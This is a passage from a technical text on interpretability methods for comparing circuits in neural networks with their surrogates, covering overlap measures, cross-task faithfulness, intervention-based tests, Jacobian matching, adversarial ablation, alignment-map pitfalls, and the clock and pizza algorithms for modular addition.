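The last measure is how well one network performs with the other's circuit. The analyst translates the surrogate's circuit into the original's components, corrupts everything else in the original and calculates F, then repeats the test in the other direction. The original has an F of 1 with the surrogate's five connections, because they include everything it uses. The surrogate, limited to the original's three connections, loses the contribution of head B. If the two copying heads' contributions add up, its F is 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44.

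This pair of networks has a recall of 1 but a rank correlation of −0.10. The surrogate does more than half of its copying through a head that the original barely uses. But if the surrogate's heads M and B attend to the same word and copy the same thing, they amount to one head split in two, which is a symmetry. The low scores are then misleading, and it is better to merge the two heads before comparing.

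### Circuits of different size

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, but the circuits differed in size. For each task they kept the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. On average, subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet") needed 0.71% of a model's connections, while questions about the colours of objects needed 3.00%. IoU can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, so these two circuits could score at most about 0.24, even if one lay entirely inside the other.

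Recall has the opposite bias, because a large circuit will contain much of any small one. Hanna and colleagues found that recall mostly followed circuit size.

A difference in circuit size limits intersection over union (IoU), which matters for surrogates because they are often smaller than their originals. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits for the same task, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. If the original uses 100 components and a small student uses 40, IoU is only 0.4 even when all 40 are correctly paired. Recall in both directions, reported with the two circuit sizes, would show that the student's circuit is contained in the original's.

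An analyst can also fix the circuit size in advance. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in every network. This removes the cap on IoU, but 1,000 connections may be too many for some networks and too few for others. They therefore describe the results as summaries of the most important connections rather than complete circuits.

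The meaning of a score also depends on how detailed the circuits are. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, the average circuit took up about a quarter of the model. Two random selections of that size have an expected IoU of about 0.14, compared with 0.005 for selections of 1%. Some overlap also comes from parts of the model that every task uses. In their connection-level circuits, every MLP layer appeared in the circuit for every task. Removing the connections common to all tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

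### Do circuits recur?

Tigges and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that separately trained models form similar circuits. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints per model, so they could follow circuits through training. They traced the indirect-object circuit in the 160-million-parameter version and found much the same sequence of steps as in GPT-2 small.

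They then used path patching, which lets a change travel only along chosen connections, to check each step in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence it. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. It stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed.

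Individual heads were less stable. One head in layer 4 of the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion, while other heads took over that role. Matching heads by position would have suggested that the mechanism had changed, even though its steps stayed the same.

This is good evidence that the same steps matter across the family, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters, because a ratio of 50% leaves half the effect to other components. The circuits also differed in some details. The smallest model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, which the larger models use to detect the repetition. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right name, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong one. An analyst who pairs heads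 by type would match them despite their opposite effects.

All Pythia models also share an architecture and a training set. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models of about a billion parameters from different families and concludes that they reach the same capabilities through different circuits. GPT-2-style models that differ only in random seed can need different numbers of heads, as He and colleagues found. It is reasonable to guess that models in one family share a circuit for a simple task, but whether a surrogate shares the original's circuit needs to be checked.

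### Training a student to share the circuit

One can also train the student to have the teacher's circuit. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions as students. One task was entity tracking, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The other was theory of mind, with questions such as where Sarah believes her book is after Tom moved it while she was away.

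They first identified the heads that matter for the task in each model, then paired student heads with teacher heads by the effect of ablation. During training they adjusted only the student's circuit heads, 11–15% of its attention heads. The loss had two parts:

loss = task loss + 0.5 · Σ (1 − CKA)

The task loss penalises answers that differ from the teacher's. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two heads' outputs arrange the same batch of prompts, even when the heads have different dimensions. The sum runs over all the pairs.

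| What the student learned to match | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and whole attention layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

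The figures are accuracies. The teachers scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the mechanism transferred, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller entity-tracking student on new prompts. They measured the CKA of 34 head pairs. For three of the pairs, they also measured how strongly the student's head attended to the right object. They then scored each head by path patching and calculated the rank correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's.

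| Smaller student | CKA of paired heads | Attention to the right object | Rank correlation of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Trained on answers | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Trained on answers and paired heads | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

As a control, they compared the student's heads with teacher heads from the same circuit that were not their partners. The CKA for these pairs stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so each head grew to resemble its own partner rather than the teacher's circuit heads in general. The CKA between partners rose partly because the training rewarded it. The other two columns are more convincing because the loss did not include attention or importance, although a rank correlation of 0.55 is still far from a full match.

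The pairing rule itself is odd. Wadhwa and colleagues define a student head's impact as the student's normal accuracy minus its accuracy without that head. For a teacher head, they also start from the *student's* normal accuracy and subtract the teacher's accuracy without the head. When they compare the two impacts, the student's normal accuracy cancels out:

|impact of student head − impact of teacher head| = |teacher's accuracy without its head − student's accuracy without its head|

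The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models about equally accurate. If removing a head from the smaller student does nothing, the student's accuracy stays at 0.68, and the head's ideal partner is one whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 17 points. Those two heads don't seem to be counterparts. Before training, paired heads were only slightly more alike (0.37) than unpaired ones. The experiment seems to measure how well training can create a correspondence more than how well ablation can find one. If so, it is unclear why random pairing does so much damage.

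### When overlap and performance disagree

Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether the overlap between two circuits predicts how well one can replace the other. They found circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 small, then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Because all the circuits came from the same network, there was no risk of pairing the wrong parts.

Overlap agreed well with cross-task faithfulness overall, with correlations of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. But much of this agreement came from easy cases, where circuits shared almost everything or almost nothing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a component overlap (IoU) of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. IoU is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both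 results.

Overlap counts every connection equally, but some connections matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues found that, on subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain edge attribution patching recovered none of the behaviour until they included 1,000 connections. The methods that did better all gave a high score to the same connection, from the input to the first MLP layer.

Later studies have found similar cases in newer models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that two circuits for variants of one task in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model have an overlap of 0.46. The first circuit achieves 96% faithfulness on the second's variant, but the second achieves only 39% on the first's.

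Circuits can also match well despite low overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits differed in structure but worked about equally well on all the words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. Part of the variation comes from the extraction method. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes two methods that find equally faithful indirect-object circuits in one model, though one of these circuits shares no heads with the standard indirect-object circuit.

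Kong and colleagues' experiment is closer to checking a surrogate. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, a model that other researchers made by retraining Qwen to fill in masked words in any order. On the indirect-object task, the two models' top 1,000 connections had an IoU of only 0.193, or about 324 shared connections. Ablating these cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of random connections from outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. So the small overlap included the connections that mattered most. These connections may not serve the same function in both models, though, since any connection that ranks high in both is likely to be important. On an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning, the IoU was 0.008.

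The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Hanna and colleagues (2025) asked whether models handle grammar and word forms ("formal" tasks) separately from reasoning and factual recall ("functional" tasks). They found no separation when they measured overlap, with a median IoU of 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between the groups. They found some separation when they measured cross-task faithfulness, with medians of 0.11 and 0.14 within the groups and 0.01 and 0.05 between them.

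They favor faithfulness because it automatically gives important connections more weight. Weighted edit distance should do the same, but in their pilot experiments it gave nearly the same score to every pair of circuits. They attribute this to EAP-IG, which ranks connections better than it estimates the size of their effects. If they are right, rank correlation may be the safer choice for now.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report both overlap and cross-task faithfulness at three circuit sizes, which seems the right practice. They also warn about dividing the score of a circuit taken from another task by the score of the task's own circuit. If the task's own circuit scores only 0.2 and the other circuit scores 0.15, the ratio is 0.75, which looks high even though both scores are low.

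Two networks can score perfectly in both directions and still work differently, because the test transfers only a list of connections, and all the activations still come from the network under test. Suppose the original uses the repeated name's position in the sentence to suppress it, and the surrogate uses its spelling. If both use corresponding heads and connections, each circuit will work perfectly in the other network. To tell them apart, an analyst has to change the information that the heads carry and compare the effects in the two networks.

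## Comparing responses to interventions

In the earlier example, the original suppresses the repeated name by its position, and the surrogate suppresses it by its spelling. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", head D, which detects the repetition, outputs the equivalent of "the first name" in the original and "John" in the surrogate. To tell the networks apart, an analyst replaces D's output in each network with the output it produces there for another sentence.

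| Sentence that supplies D's output | Original's answer | Surrogate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went…, Mary gave | John | John |
| When Mary and John went…, John gave | John | Mary |
| When Anna and Peter went…, Anna gave | Mary | John or Mary |

The patch in the top row changes both the position and the spelling, so both networks suppress "Mary" and answer "John". Each of the other two patches changes only one of these, and the networks respond differently. In the bottom row, for example, the surrogate's suppression targets "Anna", which isn't in the sentence, so the result is a tie.

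The best argument for comparing responses to interventions is that people mostly want a surrogate to predict how the original would respond to a change, such as an edited weight, a damaged component or a new kind of input. A surrogate that predicts these responses correctly is useful even if its weights look nothing like the original's. Changing a network's internal parts also puts it into states that no available test input would produce, so the analyst learns more from the same data.

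### Running the test

The analyst first decides which part b of the surrogate corresponds to part a of the original. This is easy for a transcoder because it reads and writes the same vectors as the layer it replaces. For a separately trained student, the analyst has to find the correspondence and may also need a map that picks out the relevant directions in each layer.

Next comes the same change in both networks. For an input x and a source input s, the analyst sets a and b to the values they have on s and records how much each output moves:

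Δf = f(x; a ← a(s)) − f(x)

Δg = g(x; b ← b(s)) − g(x)

Here f is the original and g the surrogate. One simple score adds up the disagreements over many pairs of x and s and divides by the size of the original's responses:

mismatch = Σ|Δf − Δg| / Σ|Δf|

The mismatch is 0 if the surrogate always responds as the original does, and 1 if the surrogate never responds. In the example with John and Mary, suppose the logit difference is 3 when a network answers Mary, −3 when it answers John and 0 for a tie. The original's logit difference changes by −6, −6 and 0, and the surrogate's changes by −6, 0 and −3, so the mismatch is 9/12, or 0.75. An analyst who had tried only the patch in the top row would have found a mismatch of 0.

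The result of the comparison also depends on the size of the change. One example is a network with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each, trained to compute exclusive-or (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, otherwise 0). An analyst can try every subcircuit of a network this small, and several give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of these stayed practically tied even on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range. Setting the neurons they shared with the full network to other values from the normal range broke the tie, because one subcircuit then followed the full network slightly more closely. Extreme values in the shared neurons were uninformative, probably because tanh flattens out and most subcircuits then respond alike. Extreme values in the neurons *outside* the subcircuits changed the full network's output in ways neither subcircuit could predict, which showed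 that both were incomplete.

An analyst can also swap whole layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds a surrogate of a reasoning model by using transcoders to approximate how it differs from its base model. The paper tests the surrogate by substituting some of its layers into the reasoning model and measuring the KL divergence between the resulting hybrid's outputs and the original's. The divergence is 0 when two models give every token the same probability. No partial replacement did worse than replacing every layer, and the divergence fell steadily as more of the original layers were restored. This suggests that each surrogate layer imitates its own counterpart, and that later layers do not compensate for the errors of earlier ones.

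That result depended on a "bridging" term in the training loss. Without it, the divergence under partial replacement rose substantially even though the surrogate's hidden states stayed close to the original's, so comparing activations would not have revealed the problem.

### A surrogate that memorises

A surrogate can fit the data and still respond wrongly, as did the transcoder that memorised a common input in Olah's absolute-value model. The full version of the model uses a separate pair of ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of each entry in a long vector. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly the same neurons as the original.

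Olah then repeated one input, a vector p with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The unit that memorised it adds this to the output:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The product p·x is the sum of the first three entries of x. If λ = 2 and b = 5, the unit stays off until that sum exceeds 2.5. At p the sum is 3 and the unit produces 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, which gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1, 0, …). The transcoder needs only one active unit for this input, compared with three active neurons in the original, because the transcoder's ordinary units have shifted so that they stay off at p. Olah found that whether such a unit forms depends on the product of how often the point is repeated and how strongly training penalises active units.

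This barely affects the output error, because the error is zero at p and the unit is off for nearly every other input. But if the first entry of p drops to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1) in the first three places, while the memorising unit gives 2 × 2.9 − 5 = 0.8 in all three. Changing one input has moved two outputs that should not depend on it.

The Jacobian records this kind of dependence in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. It therefore describes the response to a very small intervention on each input. For the first three entries at p, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has a 2 in all nine places. Changing λ cannot fix this mismatch, because a single unit responds to only one combination of the inputs and the original responds to three inputs separately.

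Jacobians also avoid much of the trouble with symmetries. For a layer of ReLU neurons,

J(x) = sum over active neurons of (output weights)(input weights)ᵀ

Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

### Matching Jacobians with random vectors

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

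‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this is 27, since the three diagonal entries are each off by 1 and the six others by 2. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be very expensive, but there is a shortcut. Let D be the difference between the Jacobians, and let v be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E‖Dv‖² = E[vᵀDᵀDv] = trace(DᵀD) = ‖D‖²

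so the average squared length of Dv equals the penalty. Training needs only the products J_original·v and J_transcoder·v, which are cheap to compute.

To check the example by hand, let each entry of v be 1 or −1 with equal chance. Two of the eight possible vectors, (1, 1, 1) and its negative, give ‖Dv‖² = 75, and the other six give 11. The average is (2 × 75 + 6 × 11)/8 = 27, as it should be. One random vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps.

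Adding this penalty removed the memorising unit, though the ordinary units for the three affected entries stayed slightly off. Olah presents the result as preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. First, training can exploit the penalty by creating units with large weights and very negative biases, which contribute large slopes while barely active. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active units discourages this. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable, because networks often spread one feature over several neurons that also serve other features (superposition). If a feature occupies ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the other things the neurons represent, and a readable surrogate need not copy those nine.

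Matching Jacobians tests the function a network computes more than the mechanism behind it. A Jacobian is the slope of a function, so two networks that compute the same function everywhere have the same Jacobian everywhere. Comparing Jacobians therefore cannot distinguish the one-neuron and two-neuron absolute-value networks, although setting a neuron to zero can. The Jacobian is useful in Olah's example because it shows that the transcoder computes a different function just outside the training data.

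Olah also points out that a transcoder can differ from the original only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the original's state after each step. For example, two sorting programs that had the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between Jacobians for six published transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters). In the late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler surrogate made of the original's own neurons, with only a few active at a time. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from units that closely resemble single neurons of the original.

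### When removing everything at once misleads

The usual test of a circuit corrupts or removes everything outside it at once. Suppose the circuit leaves out component A, which adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and component B, which subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the circuit passes. But removing either one alone moves the logit by 5, so both take part in the computation.

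A stricter test keeps each omitted component at some strength r between 0 and 1. The two components then contribute 5r_A − 5r_B, compared with 0 in the intact network. If the analyst draws the strengths at random, which is called stochastic ablation, the average error is about 1.7. If the analyst searches for the worst strengths, which is called adversarial ablation, the error is 5, with one component fully on and the other off.

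*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a decomposition that passes the joint test. Each training input gets its own component, an invented set of weights that produces the original's output on that input, and this is declared the only component that matters there. One leftover component makes everything sum to the original's weights. This decomposition reproduces every training output perfectly, but it is only a lookup table and can be built without looking inside the original. It fails as soon as components for other inputs are allowed to stay on, because they interfere.

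The stricter requirement also lets an analyst combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network's behaviour on one input and another set explains its behaviour on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. Without that property, even many explanations of single prompts do not explain the model as a whole.

### A decomposed language model under ablation

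Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 of these ended up being used, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token. Measures such as MMCS compare the parts with known mechanisms. Nobody has a set of known mechanisms for a language model, so the evidence has to come from ablation.

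A second network predicts the importance g of every part at every token, from 0 to 1. The strength of a part in a test run is

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays fully on, and a part with importance 0 can have any strength. In stochastic ablation, r is random. In adversarial ablation, an optimiser adjusts r step by step to push the output as far as possible from the original's. The method's predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used only random strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this left decompositions for which an optimiser could find strengths that made the output worse than random guessing, so they trained against both kinds.

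The table shows the loss on new text. For each loss, the last column shows the share of its training compute the original had used when it reached that loss.

| Parts left on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, others at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
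| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all parts on, the decomposed model is nearly identical to the original, but this is weak evidence because training pushed the parts to add up to the original's weights. When the parts are set to random strengths, the model gives the correct next token about 12% less probability than the original, on a geometric average. With only the most important parts on, it gives about 27% less. The same gaps look much larger in the compute column because the last small improvements in loss take most of the training.

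Random ablation harmed the model's performance less than removing all the unimportant parts, which makes sense because random strengths leave an unimportant part half on, on average. It seems wise to report both tests, since random ablation is stricter about parts whose effects cancel out, and complete removal is stricter about parts that each contribute a little.

The adversarial results are much worse:

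| Steps of adversarial search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score below 11. So at 160 steps, the search has found a way to alter supposedly unimportant parts that makes the model give high probability to wrong tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like better numbers but argue that full robustness is not the right goal. In a network with superposition, circuits that are idle on a given input still add a little noise. If 10,000 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, the total is typically about 1 in size. An optimiser that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 50, even though none of the circuits was doing anything useful. Demanding robustness against this would rule out decompositions that most people would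 consider correct.

They therefore make the optimiser use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts. Noise differs from text to text, so strengths tuned to the noise in one text shouldn't do much harm in the others, whereas a real defect in the decomposition will show up in many. They suggest testing the decomposition with ablations someone might actually perform, such as removing the parts that matter only for biology and checking that the model still handles other subjects.

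This standard is reasonable, but it doesn't fully excuse the results at 160 and 320 steps. The optimiser had to use the same strengths for 128 sequences at once, so noise in individual texts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how much robustness is enough, and suspect that much more is achievable.

The network that predicts importance is also large enough that it could in principle hide information in its choice of parts, much as the lookup table does. Based on their stated dimensions, its transformer layers alone contain about 400 million parameters, several times as many as the model it helps to explain. Leaving other parts on at random partly guards against hidden information.

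Under each method's standard training, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives. However, the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they were trained on, while the decomposition did better on the others.

### Can a flexible map make anything match?

All these tests assume that the analyst has matched the right parts of the two networks. The main objection to the interventions view is that almost any network passes if the analyst has enough freedom in choosing which parts to match.

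The objection comes from research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The analyst applies an invertible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and applies the inverse function to get activations again. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The analyst usually trains the map to maximize this score.

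*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The proof's main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any output. Under these conditions, the map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to produce that output.

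In the example with John and Mary, such a map could hide the difference between position and spelling. It could read the whole sentence from the surrogate's activations, determine which name comes second, and insert that name's spelling. The surrogate would then respond to every patch as the original does, but only because the map performs the step on which the two networks differ.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm first determines whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. With a flexible map, even models with random weights, which can't do the task, scored 100% on sentences not used to train the map. With a map that only rotates the activations, the score came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

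The usual reply is that analysts should restrict the map and test it on meaningfully new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' results support this. Their main test used new sentences with names already seen in training. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the rotation also did reasonably well. The map therefore seems to have memorised names in the random model and found something real in the trained one. Analysts testing a surrogate should therefore use new names and sentence types, as well as new combinations of old ones.

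An analyst who restricts the map to rotations could report a difference where there is none, because networks may store some information in ways that a rotation can't isolate. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple maps can also mislead, by joining two unrelated directions in a layer. Suppose one coordinate, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. An invertible linear map gives the new coordinates u = g and w = n − g. For "The man next to the counter", u = −1 and w = 0. If we replace u with 1, its value in a sentence about a woman, mapping back gives n = w +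 u = 1. The verb changes to "are", as if it depended on gender.

They trained a map that produces this effect in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The map needed only a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, and it worked on held-out sentences.

Their other case is one that a researcher could easily have believed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition. After a swap with a sum that has no carry, the model's answer to 27 + 64 should change from 91 to 81, and such swaps usually worked. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need those dimensions to add. (This is strong evidence but not proof, since networks sometimes compensate for a missing component.)

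A match under swapping is therefore more convincing if ablating the matched part also damages the behaviour in both networks. Fixing the map before looking at any intervention results also helps. Transcoders and parameter decompositions come with a map because they share the original's coordinates, and aligning the weights provides one for an extracted copy. A distilled student with a different width and depth usually has no such map, so the objection is hardest to answer for students.

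## Comparing algorithms when many mechanisms fit

Requiring the parts of two networks to match may be too strict a test. A student network may combine two of its teacher's steps in one layer, or spread one step over many attention heads, and still follow the same procedure. Similarly, programmers consider an algorithm unchanged when someone rewrites it in another language.

The best argument for comparing algorithms is that one network often contains several circuits that pass the usual tests, and one circuit often fits several descriptions. An analyst who finds one circuit in the original and another in the surrogate could report a difference even if the surrogate is an exact copy. It seems sounder to ask whether the two networks implement the same algorithm, because the answer shouldn't depend on which valid circuit the analyst finds.

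### Two readings of one neuron

A small exclusive-or network with inputs a and b shows how one circuit can fit two descriptions. It has three neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(1 − a − b)

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron h₂ detects that both inputs are 1, and h₃ detects that neither is. The role of h₁ depends on where the analyst draws the line between off and on. If an activation of 1 counts as on, h₁ detects that at least one input is 1, and the network computes "at least one, but not both" from h₁ and h₂. If only an activation of 2 counts as on, h₁ duplicates h₂, and the network computes "not both, and not neither" from h₂ and h₃. Both descriptions fit every activation and every output.

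An intervention can decide between the two descriptions. Suppose the output is 0.2 + 0.8h₁ − 1.8h₂ − 0.2h₃, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1. When one input is 1, setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, which counts as 0, as the "at least one" description predicts. A second network with output 0.8 + 0.2h₁ − 1.2h₂ − 0.8h₃ has the same activations and outputs on all four pairs of inputs, but the same intervention lowers its output only to 0.8, which still counts as 1, as the other description predicts. The two networks follow different steps, though a coarser description, "check that exactly one input is 1", is true of both.

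### Counting the valid explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted every explanation that passed the usual tests in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in all.

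They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A placement passed if swapping activations between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements that passed.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks tested to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits.

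When so many circuits fit the same network, it is hard to defend a claim that a surrogate reproduces "the" circuit of the original. Two analysts who each picked one of the 85 circuits at random from the same network would agree about once in 85 attempts. A more defensible claim would be that a particular circuit passes the same tests in both networks, or that the two networks have the same set of valid circuits.

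Part of the problem is weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, each sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit with only A or only B passes a fidelity test. The paper shows that adding interventions on single components leaves only one possible circuit in this case. For example, suppose the network outputs 1 if either pathway carries a 1. When both carry 0, setting B to 1 changes the output, which the A-only circuit can't explain.

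Toy networks may also exaggerate the problem, since a task with only four possible inputs rules out few explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models from three families. It finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. But the alternatives in larger models are not all the same mechanism under different names. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found with different defensible choices of method are not functionally interchangeable.

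Having several valid explanations of a single network also seems fine if the goal is only to predict and control it, since any explanation that makes this possible is enough. It is more of a concern when comparing a surrogate with the original, because two networks can share one valid explanation and differ on others, as the two exclusive-or networks do.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether two networks use the same algorithm concerns modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Zhong and colleagues named this the clock algorithm and described a second one, the pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two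 numbers' positions and uses its direction to compute the answer.

On a 12-hour clock face, where each hour is 30°, three sums with the answer 8 show the difference:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: angles added | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre | Pizza: direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 90°, 150° | 240° | 120° | 0.87 | 240° |
| 9 + 11 | 270°, 330° | 600° = 240° | 300° | 0.87 | 600° = 240° |
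| 1 + 7 | 30°, 210° | 240° | none | 0 | none |

The midpoints for 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 lie on opposite sides of the centre, but doubling their angles gives the same direction. The midpoint for 1 + 7 is the centre, which has no direction, so the pizza algorithm fails on that sum. Trained networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies, meaning that the numbers wrap around each circle a different number of times. Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

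For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/59. The two algorithms then give a candidate answer c these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare a transformer with constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, and one with ordinary learned attention. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two inputs. It is high if the network adds the inputs' positions, which treats them alike, and lower if it multiplies them, as the clock algorithm requires. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's logit depends mainly on the difference a − b. The constant-attention network scored 0.99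 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, which suggests the pizza algorithm. The other network scored 0.33 and 0.85, which suggests the clock.

The two networks also behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy and the other reached 100%.

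Their evidence also includes how well the two formulas fit. With a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance even in artificial logits computed from the pizza formula, so the 75% is no evidence that the network is partly a clock. The 81% follows from the pizza formula's extra factor, |cos|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is ½. The shared variance is therefore (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π², or about 0.81.

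### One algorithm or two

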